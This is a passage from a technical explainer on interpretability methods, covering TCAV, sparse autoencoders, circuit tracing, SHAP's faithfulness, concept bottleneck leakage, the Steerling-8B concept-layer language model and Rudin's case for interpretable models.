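4. For each zebra picture x, it calculates how fast the zebra score would rise if the activations moved slightly along v. This is S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v, where f(x) stands for the activations and h for the rest of the network.
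5. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive.

Suppose the layer has two neurons and v is (0.6, 0.8). A picture with gradient (2, −1) has S = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4 and counts towards the score, while one with gradient (1, −1) has S = 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 and does not. Only the sign of S affects the score, so a tiny positive effect counts as much as a large one. As with any gradient, S is 0 where the output has saturated.

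Any set of pictures, even a meaningless one, produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random photographs, and keep a concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5. They rejected "dotted" for zebras on this basis, despite its high score.

"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" tests TCAV against a known answer, using networks trained on pictures with captions that were sometimes wrong. Removing the captions showed how far each network relied on the picture itself, and the TCAV scores matched this closely. When 50 people judged from heat maps whether a network relied more on the picture or the caption, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. However, they saw only four pictures per task, while a TCAV score summarises a whole class.

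TCAV works on a network that has already been trained, unlike concept bottleneck models, which engineers train to predict named concepts before making their final prediction. But a concept vector represents whatever the user's examples have in common. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, pinstripes ranked highest, so the vector may partly have represented suits. The user also has to think of the concept beforehand, which limited TCAV in tests by Adebayo and colleagues.

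### Why single neurons mix meanings

Examining neurons one by one avoids having to choose concepts in advance, but it often fails in language models because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) attributes this partly to *superposition*, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so cannot give each concept its own neuron.

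Two neurons can represent three concepts if each concept has its own direction:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Neither neuron stands for a single concept, but if only one concept is present, the pair of values identifies it. When A and B occur together, their values add up to (0.5, 0.87), which the network would also produce for a negative amount of C. Superposition therefore works best when few concepts are present at once.

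### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such directions without being told what they mean. It is a small network that researchers train on the activations of the model they want to explain. An encoder turns the activations h into a list of feature strengths z, usually much longer than h. A decoder then rebuilds the activations as b + Dz, where each column of D is the direction of one feature and b is a constant. Training minimises

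‖h − (b + Dz)‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises the total strength of the features.

In the example above, the activations (1, 0) could come from A at strength 1, or from A at strength 2 with B and C at strength 1 each. Both rebuild the activations perfectly, but the second has four times the penalty, so training favours using A alone. The penalty also shrinks feature strengths. With λ = 0.2, the best strength for A is 0.9 instead of 1, because the reduction in penalty outweighs the small reconstruction error. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes several designs that avoid this shrinkage, such as keeping a fixed number of the strongest features.

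A low value of this objective doesn't guarantee that the features are the ones the model uses. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) adds that the encoder only approximates the best strengths, and that its errors are largest when features are correlated or form a hierarchy.

To label a feature, a researcher or another language model reads the passages in which it is most active and writes a short description, such as "Texas". Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a label as a hypothesis to be tested on new passages, including near misses. Even a good label can mislead when the feature is inactive. For example, a "city" feature may stay inactive on the word "Paris" because a more specific "Paris" feature already carries the information that Paris is a city.

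### Tracing an answer through a circuit

A list of active features does not show how the model combined them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that such a list describes each set of activations in isolation, while behaviour comes from components interacting across layers. A *circuit* is a small group of components, together with the connections between them, that accounts for one behaviour. Searching for circuits and their features is part of *mechanistic interpretability*.

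In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trace circuits with *attribution graphs*. A transformer's MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which sit between its attention layers, process the information at each token. The researchers replace these layers with a *transcoder*. Like a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder uses few active features, but it learns to produce an MLP layer's output from its input instead of rebuilding a set of activations.

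For one prompt, they add correction terms for whatever the transcoder gets wrong, and hold the attention weights at the values they had in the original model. Each feature's input is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier parts of the graph. The contribution of feature s to feature t is

A(s → t) = aₛ × w(s → t)

where aₛ is the activation of s and w is the weight of the connection. The full graph can have millions of connections, so a program prunes it. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained.

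Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph contains these steps:

1. The word "Dallas" activates features for Dallas, which activate features for Texas.
2. The word "capital" activates features that promote naming a capital.
3. The Texas features and the capital-naming features together activate features that promote "Austin".
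4. These raise the score of "Austin", which the model outputs.

The researchers also found a shortcut that operates alongside this two-step route.

The graph describes the replacement model, which could reach the same answer differently from the original. Lindsey and colleagues therefore tested the graph on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the capital-naming features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. They then suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento".

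This example is a success, but the researchers report that the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The method also doesn't explain why attention moved information from one token to another. Ameisen and colleagues traced how a model completes the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group" with "DAG" after an initial "N". The word "National" had almost no influence in the resulting graph, and they suspect that it acted mainly through the attention weights.

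### Present, used and correctly named

Calling a set of activations "Texas features" can involve three separate claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The layer contains information about the state. | A classifier can read the state from the activations of new prompts. |
| The model uses this information. | Changing the information changes the answer in the predicted way, and suitable controls do not. |
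| "Texas" is the right label. | The label predicts when the feature is active, including on near misses such as Oklahoma. |

A *linear probe* is a linear classifier trained on activations, like the one in TCAV's third step, to test whether the information is present. Probes can find information that no single feature captures. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports that a probe on a neutrino physics model predicted errors in the reconstructed direction with an AUROC of 0.925, while no single feature of a sparse autoencoder passed the researchers' tests for the same quantity. AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5. But a successful probe does not show that the model uses the information, since the later layers may not use it.

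To test whether a network uses a feature, researchers change the activations and observe the output, but the result depends on what replaces the original values. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave a small language model questions about capitals with two possible answers. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect, because the values were nearly the same for every question. The model depended on these neurons, but there was no sign that they carried anything specific to a particular capital.

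Editing a sparse autoencoder's features carries a further risk. If a program changes z to z′ and feeds the rebuilt activations b + Dz′ to the model, it also discards everything the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the intended change:

h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

An edit to a network's activations can change its answer through a route that the model does not normally use. In an experiment by Makelov and colleagues, an edit did this by transferring a signal into a normally dormant part of the activations. An edit can also fail to reveal a route that the model does use. If two routes each suffice for an answer, blocking only one leaves the answer unchanged, as with occlusion in the loan rule.

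The California swap is fairly strong evidence that the model uses these features, because damage alone would be unlikely to produce the capital that the graph predicted. The suppression experiments are weaker evidence on their own, since they set features to negative multiples of their original values, and the model may never produce such values itself. Neither kind of experiment proves that the labels are exact, because a "Texas" feature that also responded to Oklahoma might pass both tests.

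### SHAP scores for internal features

Interventions take a separate run of the model for each feature and input, so it would be convenient if input-scoring methods could predict their results. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested this on GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 124 million parameters. They trained two classifiers to judge film reviews as positive or negative from the features of a sparse autoencoder, and calculated SHAP values for those features. They then increased each of 116 features inside GPT-2 and measured how far its preference shifted between "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word. The rank correlations were:

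| Score | With size of effect | With direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear classifier | 0.256 | −0.054 (not significant) |
| SHAP, small neural network | 0.279 | −0.157 (not significant) |
| Weights of the linear classifier | 0.096 (not significant) | 0.410 |

SHAP values therefore gave a moderate indication of which features mattered, but not of whether a feature pushed GPT-2 towards "wonderful" or "awful".

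Averaging may partly explain the failure on direction. A linear classifier's SHAP values depend on how far each feature is above or below its average. Over many similar reviews these differences nearly cancel, so the sign of the mean SHAP value is close to arbitrary. In a separate test that removed active features from single sentences, each sentence's own SHAP values did better on direction than the averaged ones. For the linear classifier, their correlation was still weak at 0.14, compared with −0.31 for the averaged values.

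The scores also reflect how the classifiers use the features, while the interventions measured the features' effects in GPT-2, which may use them differently. In another test, SHAP values identified the features that changed when the researchers added a clause expressing sentiment (AUROC 0.792), but not when they deleted the word that expressed it (0.520). Xie and Al-Moubayed found that SHAP and two gradient methods agreed much better with one another than with the measured effects, so agreement between methods is poor evidence of faithfulness. The study covers one small model and one task, and none of the correlations was reliable across random samples of 20 features.

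### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even a circuit that passes its tests may be only one of many that do. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could compute this as "either, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The network was small enough for the researchers to check every possible circuit, and 85 reproduced its behaviour perfectly. On average, the neurons in each of these circuits could be interpreted as logical operations in about 536 consistent ways. When the researchers started from two candidate algorithms instead, they found both in the network, in 159 places altogether.

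Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number but did not remove the problem.

One reply Méloux and colleagues discuss is that an explanation that predicts and controls a model's behaviour may be good enough, even if it is not the only one. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulation of mechanics, which describe a system in different terms but predict the same results. This defence is reasonable for an engineer who wants to change a model's answer, but it does not help someone who wants to know which steps the model took. For that purpose, researchers could require more of a circuit, for example that it account for the components it leaves out. Preferring the smallest circuit did not narrow the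 candidates to one explanation in these experiments.

Yavuz found something similar in three language models with one to two billion parameters, so the finding may not be limited to tiny networks. One question linked the Eiffel Tower to Paris through France. Replacing the values of 12 neurons with their values from a question that asked only for the country changed the answer to "France". In 17 of the 28 cases where such a swap changed the model's preference, at least two non-overlapping groups of neurons were each enough to change it.

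Different circuits may carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied how five language models copy a token that appeared earlier in a sequence. They extracted 75 circuits using common and rare tokens. The circuits had different connections, but connections specific to one group of tokens also helped with the others. A shared core achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model. On this view, the search algorithm returns one of many interchangeable versions of a single mechanism.

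In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) disputes that this holds more widely. He asked whether two competent analysts would file the same description of a model under the European Union's AI Act, which requires technical documentation for high-risk systems. He ran circuit searches on GPT-2 Small with thousands of combinations of published settings, and turned each circuit into a statement about where the behaviour was located and how widely it was spread. The statements differed for 73.2% of pairs of settings. The most common statement located the behaviour in the early layers, and the next most common in the late layers. The circuits also behaved differently, with agreement barely above chance.

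Part of the 73.2% reflects differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared only the locations of equal-sized circuits, the figure fell to 27%, compared with 38% for random circuits. The searches therefore find something real, but an auditor could not rely on a single search. Bayat Makou and colleagues used one search algorithm and varied the inputs, while Mahale also varied the algorithm and the measure of success. Circuits from one procedure may thus be interchangeable even if circuits from different procedures are not. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) also found that the procedure matters, since two search methods applied to the same task and model produced circuits that shared on average only 23% of their combined components.

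### Comparison with simpler tools

Training a sparse autoencoder or transcoder takes a lot of computation, and recent results raise doubts about how much it adds. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that circuits made of ordinary neurons were as small and faithful as those made of autoencoder features. About 200 neurons almost fully accounted for how an eight-billion-parameter Llama model matches verbs to their subjects. Earlier comparisons had favoured autoencoders partly because those comparisons used the output of each MLP layer, where the neurons' values are already mixed together. Arora and colleagues also repeated the city, state and capital experiment with neurons and got similar results.

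However, a neuron circuit that describes one answer well may be a poor description of the task as a whole. Across six tasks, Li and Subramani found that the neurons that appeared in the circuits for at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of the circuit for a typical example.

A more basic test is whether the learned directions are better than random ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares a normal autoencoder with one whose decoder directions stay close to their random starting values, and another whose directions never change from them:

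| | Trained | Close to random | Fixed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in activations explained | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| Accuracy of probes using five features | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Score for editing the model's behaviour | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.49 |

Training the autoencoder greatly improves reconstruction but has much less effect on the tasks people want the features for. A feature that works in a probe or an edit is therefore weak evidence that the autoencoder has found the model's own units.

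Simple methods often do better than autoencoder features when the target is known in advance. To control which language a model writes in, one can subtract the average activations for other languages from the average for the desired language, then add the difference to the model's activations. In a benchmark that Lamsiyah and colleagues review, this method scored 84.5, while the same procedure with autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two versions worked on different layers, so the features may not explain the whole gap. In text classification, some studies found that autoencoder features did better, but their advantage shrank when researchers compared them with stronger probes on the original activations.

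Sparse autoencoders don't need labelled examples, so they are easier to justify when nobody knows what to look for. Principal component analysis, an older method that finds the main directions of variation in data, doesn't need them either. In the neutrino model, however, principal component analysis merged two properties of the detector signals into one direction, while the sparse autoencoder separated them.

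## Models built to be interpretable, and the case for and against them

The methods described so far are attempts to explain a model that has already been trained. The alternative is to build an intrinsically interpretable model from the start. Engineers have long had several ways to do this for tabular data. Images and text are harder because a single pixel means nothing by itself and a word's meaning depends on the words around it.

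### Trees, rule lists and point scores

A decision tree applies a series of tests to an input. A tree for the loan rule first tests whether income is high and, if it is, outputs approval. Otherwise it tests whether savings are high, and outputs approval if they are and refusal if they aren't. A rule list presents the same steps as a column of if-then statements, and the first condition that applies determines the output.

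To keep a tree small, a training program can minimise

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of leaves

where a leaf is a point at which the tree stops and gives an output. With λ = 0.01, an extra leaf is worth adding only if it corrects more than 1% of the training cases. The number of possible trees grows so fast with the number of features that many programs choose one question at a time, and may miss the best tree.

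A point score gives each condition a number of points and compares the total with a threshold. The loan rule becomes:

| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| High income | 1 |
| High savings | 1 |
| **Approve at** | **1 or more** |

The stricter lender, who requires both conditions, uses the same points but approves at 2.

A readable model can still allow more than one explanation of a decision. The tree above approves the applicant at (1,1) after checking only her income. A tree that checks savings first makes the same decision for every applicant, but it approves this one after checking only her savings. The point score gives her 2 points, one more than she needs. All three models represent the same rule exactly, but she could still reasonably ask which condition got her the loan.

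Decision trees and rule lists become unreadable when they grow too large, and they are no help if the inputs have no meaning. A tree that splits on whether the 4,031st pixel is brighter than 0.3 is simple, but nobody can say what feature of the image that split detects.

### Additive models

A generalised additive model replaces points with curves:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

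Here p is the predicted probability, the left side is its log-odds, β is a constant, and each f is a curve that training fits to one feature. If every curve is a straight line, the model is ordinary logistic regression.

Suppose a lender's model predicts repayment with an intercept of β = −1. An income of £40,000 contributes 1.5 and savings of £2,000 contribute −0.5, so the total is 0 and the probability of repayment is 1/2. If the income curve rises to 2.5 at £60,000, an applicant with that income and the same savings has a total of 1 and a probability of 0.73. Moving from £40,000 to £60,000 adds 1 to any applicant's total, whatever their savings, so a reader can study the income curve by itself. Income makes no difference where the curve is flat, while small differences in income matter a great deal where it steps suddenly.

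Engineers usually shift each curve so that its average over the data is 0. Its height at an applicant's value for that feature then equals the feature's interventional Shapley value, in log-odds. The income curve contains more information than the applicant's Shapley value for income, because it also shows the model's response to every other income.

Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. These patients did die less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively, so using the model to decide who needs treatment would have been dangerous. An additive model shows asthma's contribution as a negative number, which a doctor can question and an engineer can remove.

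Additive models cannot represent every rule. Suppose a lender approved only people with either high income or high savings, but not both. In an additive model, the scores of an applicant with neither and an applicant with both add up to the same total as the scores of the two applicants with just one. The first two applicants therefore can't both score below an approval threshold that the other two both reach. Engineers can add terms for pairs of features, shown as coloured grids, but 50 features form 1,225 pairs. Curves are also hard to interpret when features are correlated. If income and savings always rise and fall together, training can move part of the effect from one curve to the other without changing any prediction on the data.

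### Prototypes and concept bottlenecks

An interpretable model for photographs must first turn pixels into something people recognise. A *prototype network* learns a set of reference patches, called prototypes, each tied to part of a training photograph. It measures how closely some part of a new image resembles each prototype, then adds up the similarities using learned weights. If a bird's head has a similarity of 0.9 to one prototype and its wing 0.2 to another, and the weights are 2 and 1, the score for the species is 2.0. A user can compare the matched patches side by side. The sum is easy to follow, but the similarities come from an ordinary deep network, which might match two heads by colour, shape or lighting.

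A *concept bottleneck model* uses named concepts instead:

input → concepts → output

In a concept bottleneck model, one part of the network predicts concepts such as "red wing" from an image of a bird. A second part, often a single linear layer, predicts the species from the concept values alone. If the model predicts the wrong wing colour, a user can correct that value and see the new prediction. Training the model requires images with concept labels, which are expensive to produce.

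Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, distinguish three ways to train the two parts. In independent training, the second part learns from the true concept labels. In sequential training, it learns from the first part's finished predictions. In joint training, both learn at once by minimising

λ × concept error + output error

A *hard* bottleneck uses independent training and passes on only a yes or no for each concept, while a *soft* one uses joint training and passes on numbers between 0 and 1.

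### Leakage

Soft values can carry information that their names don't mention. Suppose a network reads scanned application files, predicts "high income" and "high savings", and then applies the loan rule. It could learn these values for the first concept:

| Applicant | True value of "high income" | Predicted value |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0.1 |
| (0,1) | 0 | 0.4 |
| (1,0) and (1,1) | 1 | 0.9 |

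The predictions are all correct when rounded. But the difference between 0.1 and 0.4 depends on savings, so the second part of the network can compute the decision from the income value alone, an effect called *leakage*. Parisini and colleagues trained models on a task of this form, where the output is 1 if either of two concepts is present. As they reduced λ, the values for the first concept came to resemble the final answer more than the concept itself.

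They measure leakage from the output into a concept as

max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

H(y) is the uncertainty about the output y. I(c; y) is how much of that uncertainty the true concept value c removes, and I(ĉ; y) is how much the predicted value ĉ removes. If the four kinds of applicant are equally common, knowing whether income is high removes 38% of the uncertainty about the decision. The leaky values in the table remove all of it, so the leakage score is 0.62. A second score measures how much more information the predicted concepts contain about each other than the true ones do.

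Leakage makes it unsafe to correct a model's concept values. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from concepts visible in a biopsy, such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't among the concepts, so training may encode that information in the value for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade then unknowingly changes the model's information about the spread too. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model for photographs that encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" because the name helps to predict "male".

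*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports leakage scores for one training run of each of four designs. An ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.05. A concept embedding model, which represents each concept as a vector and so has more room for hidden information, scored 0.10, and a probabilistic version scored 0.11. The fourth design scored 0.002, but it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, and a low score is reassuring only if the output depends on the concepts. Leakage is also difficult to measure because mutual information has to be estimated. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) proposed a different measure and found, mainly on synthetic data, that its stability depended on the classifier used to estimate it.

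*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) discusses hard concepts as one remedy, because a yes or no leaves little room for anything else. The price can be high. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, compared hard and soft designs with an opaque network on three sets of images:

| Images | Opaque network | Hard bottlenecks | Soft bottlenecks |
|---|---|---|---|
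| CUB (bird species) | 73% | 72–73% | 70–74% |
| Pascal-Part (objects labelled by part) | 89% | 52–70% | 80–83% |
| PartImageNet (objects labelled by part) | 77% | 9–10% | 71–75% |

PartImageNet has 40 concepts for 158 classes, and many classes share the same parts. A model given the true yes/no concept values predicted the class correctly only about 12% of the time. The soft models' 71–75% accuracy must therefore come mostly from information that the concept labels don't contain. The hard models leaked almost nothing and predicted 98% of the concepts correctly, but were nearly useless for classification.

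*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that making a model predict only from an incomplete list of concepts can badly reduce its accuracy. Some designs therefore give the second part of the network a bypass, an unlabelled channel straight from the input. A bypass can let users see how much unlabelled information there is, though it doesn't remove it.

### A language model with a concept layer

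Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, has combined a concept layer with such a bypass in Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. The company released the base model in February 2026. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and training. All the results below were reported by the model's makers.

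No suitable list of concepts existed for general text, so Steerling's developers created one. A language model attached about 500 million short tags to 44 million passages. A program then grouped similar tags, discarded incoherent groups and merged duplicates, and a language model named what remained. The list has 33,732 named concepts, including some extra labels for tone and similar properties. A second model used the list to label about 11 billion passages of training text. A language model rated a sample of these labels for relevance on a scale of 1 to 5, and the average was 2.94, so Steerling learned its concepts from fairly noisy labels.

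The concept layer comes just before the model's final step, which scores every possible token. It splits the transformer's final activations h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Each named concept has a learned direction, and k is the sum of these directions weighted by how active each concept is. The second part, u, is the same kind of sum for about 100,000 further concepts that the model forms without labels. The third part, ε, is the residual, whatever is left of h. Because the final step is linear, the score of a token y is

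score(y) = k·W_y + u·W_y + ε·W_y

where W_y is the model's weight vector for that token. The first two terms split further into one contribution per concept. The released design uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts for each token, so a reader gets up to 160 contributions and a residual, which add up exactly to the score.

The sum is exact because the residual is defined as h − k − u, so the parts would add up even if the concept directions were random. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that if the residual dominated, the sum would still be exact but would explain almost nothing. They therefore train the model to keep the residual small, and they measure the concept layer's share of the contributions, ignoring signs. That share was 87.6% for the finished base model and 89.3% after training to follow instructions.

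By this measure, 11–12% of a prediction bypasses all the concepts. The share that bypasses the named concepts is larger, because the 87.6% includes the contribution of unnamed ones. The measure also ignores signs, which can understate the residual's role. For example, if the named concepts contribute 5, the unnamed ones −4 and the residual 1, the concept layer's share is 90%, but the residual supplies half of the final score of 2.

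People have to interpret the unnamed concepts after training, much as they do the features of a sparse autoencoder. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) does this by listing the words that each concept promotes most strongly, and finds concepts for British spelling and for typing errors. The unnamed concepts mostly scored 0.20–0.30 on a measure of coherence calculated from the model's representations, compared with 0.35–0.45 for the named ones.

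*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier Guide Labs design that had no residual, so every prediction had to pass through concepts. But when Madsen and colleagues trained a smaller model without the residual, its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%, and the company kept the residual. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that deleting the residual from the finished model had little effect on several benchmarks, which suggests that the model doesn't rely on it much for those tasks.

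### Do Steerling's concepts mean what they say?

A concept's contribution can be exact even when its name is wrong or incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. Steerling's concept strengths are soft values, so they can carry information beyond the named concept, a problem called leakage. To discourage this, its developers often replaced the predicted concepts with the true labels early in training, then phased this out because no labels are available when people use the model.

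A language model rated how well each sampled concept's name matched the words the concept promotes, giving an average of 3.77 out of 5. The researchers also tested whether adding a concept's direction to the activations made the model write about that concept. In a late version from the main training run, about a third of the less common concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers steered. They then trained the model to respond to steering, which raised its steering score from 1.02 to 1.15 on a scale from 0 to 2 that combined the concept's presence with fluency. Naming the concept in the prompt had already scored 1.16 with the earlier version.

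The layer also leaves most of the network unexplained. It might show that a "Texas" concept raised the score of "Austin", but not how the transformer got from "Dallas" to "Texas". Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim to make the whole model understandable.

### Masks and training passages

Steerling is a diffusion language model, trained to fill in random tokens that have been replaced with a special mask. Because the model has learned to treat masks as missing words, testing a prompt by masking words largely avoids the problem of off-distribution inputs. Steerling's developers continued masking prompts during instruction training to preserve this property.

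However, Madsen and colleagues score the words of a prompt using Integrated Gradients, with the mask as the baseline. Only the two ends of its path are states the model was trained on, although they say the path runs through such states. The points in between are blends of a mask and a word, such as half of each, which never occur in text. Masking the word outright would avoid these blends, but like any form of occlusion, it can miss a word's importance when another word gives the model the same information.

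Steerling also retrieves training passages. The release announcement says these "drove the output", but Madsen and colleagues describe them more cautiously. The system finds passages with similar representations. It does not estimate how the output would have changed without them, which is what influence functions are designed to estimate.

### What the concept layer costs

To isolate the effect of the concept layer, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without it, varying the amount of computation by up to a factor of a thousand. They tested both diffusion models and ordinary models that predict the next token. In both families, error fell at least as fast with more computation in models with the layer as in those without it. The makers describe the layer's penalty as small and fixed across scales.

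Part of the apparent advantage is an artefact of the concept list's fixed size. The concept layer takes up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model but only 4% in Steerling, which puts the smallest models at a disadvantage that shrinks as models grow. From the small models, the researchers predicted a validation loss of 2.61 for Steerling, but the actual loss was 2.72 (lower is better). Their four measures of interpretability also improved with scale, though training directly targeted three of them.

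The makers also compared Steerling with other open models of similar size, using average scores on seven benchmarks for base models and six for models trained to follow instructions:

| Model | Base | Instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
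| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Steerling's main training run covered 1.2 trillion tokens and took about 21 days on 320 graphics processors. A further run covered 150 billion tokens. The other models used between 2 and 16 times as much computation. As a base model, Steerling scores about 6 points below the average of the others, which supports its makers' description of it as competitive for the computation it used. After instruction training, the gap is about 12 points. The table doesn't show how much of either gap comes from the concept layer, because nobody trained an otherwise identical eight-billion-parameter model without that layer on the same data.

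### Networks with few connections

Another way to make a network more readable is to remove most of its connections. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models trained with most of their weights forced to zero. The researchers then searched for the smallest circuit that could perform each of several simple tasks. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar training loss. Deleting them badly damaged performance, so the models depended on them. The researchers also trained sparse models together with linear maps to and from an existing ordinary model, which might help explain that model.

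*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained individually, unlike the weights of ordinary models. Weight sparsity therefore comes closer than Steerling to making the computation itself readable. But training doesn't specify which concepts a weight-sparse model uses, so people still have to work out what each part means. The evidence from circuits also covers only simple behaviours.

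### Rudin's argument

Rudin argues against using opaque models for high-stakes decisions partly because a post hoc explanation of a model that needs explaining must sometimes be wrong. If an explanation gave the same output as the model for every input, it would be the same function, and a lender could use it in place of the model. An explanation that is simple enough to read but is a different function must disagree with the model on some inputs. If it agrees with the model for 90% of applicants, it is wrong for the other 10%, and an applicant can't tell whether it is wrong for her.

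This argument is convincing for explanations that imitate a model, such as the linear model that ProPublica built for COMPAS, but it applies less well to other kinds. The explanation "You would have been approved with an income of £45,000" is exactly true if the model approves the same application with that income. It leaves out most of the model's behaviour, but readers make an error only if they draw a wider conclusion from it, for example that every applicant with that income gets a loan.

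Critics of post-hoc explanation have some support from computer science. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, though it argues against them, cites proofs that finding explanations that are both readable and exactly faithful is typically NP-hard or worse for all but very restricted models.

Rudin also argues that lenders and courts often don't need an opaque model in the first place. The *Rashomon set*, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event, contains all the models that predict almost as well as the best one:

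{h : L(h) ≤ L(h*) + δ}

Here L is the error, h* is the best model and δ is a small tolerance. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a readable model, which is a reason to search for one but not proof that it exists. Semenova and colleagues found in 2022 that these sets are large in practice, as Madsen and colleagues recount.

A large Rashomon set also makes it harder to learn about the world from a model. As an argument against post hoc methods, Madsen and colleagues cite work by Brunet and colleagues in which models with nearly identical accuracy had contradictory explanations, such as opposite signs for the same feature. Choosing a readable model doesn't solve this problem. In the earlier example where income and savings always match, a rule based on either one is equally accurate and readable. The lender knows which rule it uses but can't tell which one describes why people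 repay.

### How often readable models are as accurate

Rudin's main example, which uses tabular data, is a short rule list that predicts rearrest for men aged 18 to 20, for defendants aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. Rudin reports that on data from Florida the list was as accurate as COMPAS, which uses 130 or more factors. Rearrest depends on many things that no form records, which helps explain why so many models have similar accuracy. The example shows that an opaque tool can be unnecessary, but one dataset isn't enough to establish how often.

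The image results of Alshami and colleagues show that accuracy depends heavily on the concepts available. Experts already use attributes such as wing colour to identify bird species, and on that task hard bottlenecks came within a percentage point of the opaque network. On Pascal-Part the best hard model was 19 points behind, and on PartImageNet the gap was 67 points. These gaps don't rule out an accurate readable model, since a longer list of concepts might close them, but somebody would have to think of those concepts and label them.

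For text, Steerling's small-scale comparisons suggest that a concept layer need not reduce accuracy much. They support Rudin's argument less than they seem to, because only the model's last step is readable and part of each prediction goes through unnamed concepts and the residual. Nobody has shown how something like a rule list could do the work of a general-purpose language model, so the choice Rudin recommends isn't yet available for many tasks.

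### When the readable part is misleading

A concept bottleneck model can predict its named concepts correctly for the wrong reasons, which undermines the trust those names are meant to provide. Alshami and colleagues tested the bird models on artificial pictures in which one attribute had been swapped for another. The models recognised the new attribute only 28–34% of the time, worse than chance, even though five of the six had predicted 95–96% of the concepts correctly on ordinary test images. They had probably memorised which attributes usually go with each species. A model that does this recognises the species first, then predicts "red wing" because that species normally has one.

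The researchers also used Grad-CAM to see which part of an image each concept depended on. For birds, only 26–40% of the heatmap's intensity fell on the correct body part, and on Pascal-Part only 6–7% fell on the correct part. Grad-CAM's maps are coarse, which lowers the scores for small parts. A sharper method raised the figure for birds to 53–68%, but the figure for Pascal-Part never exceeded 10%.

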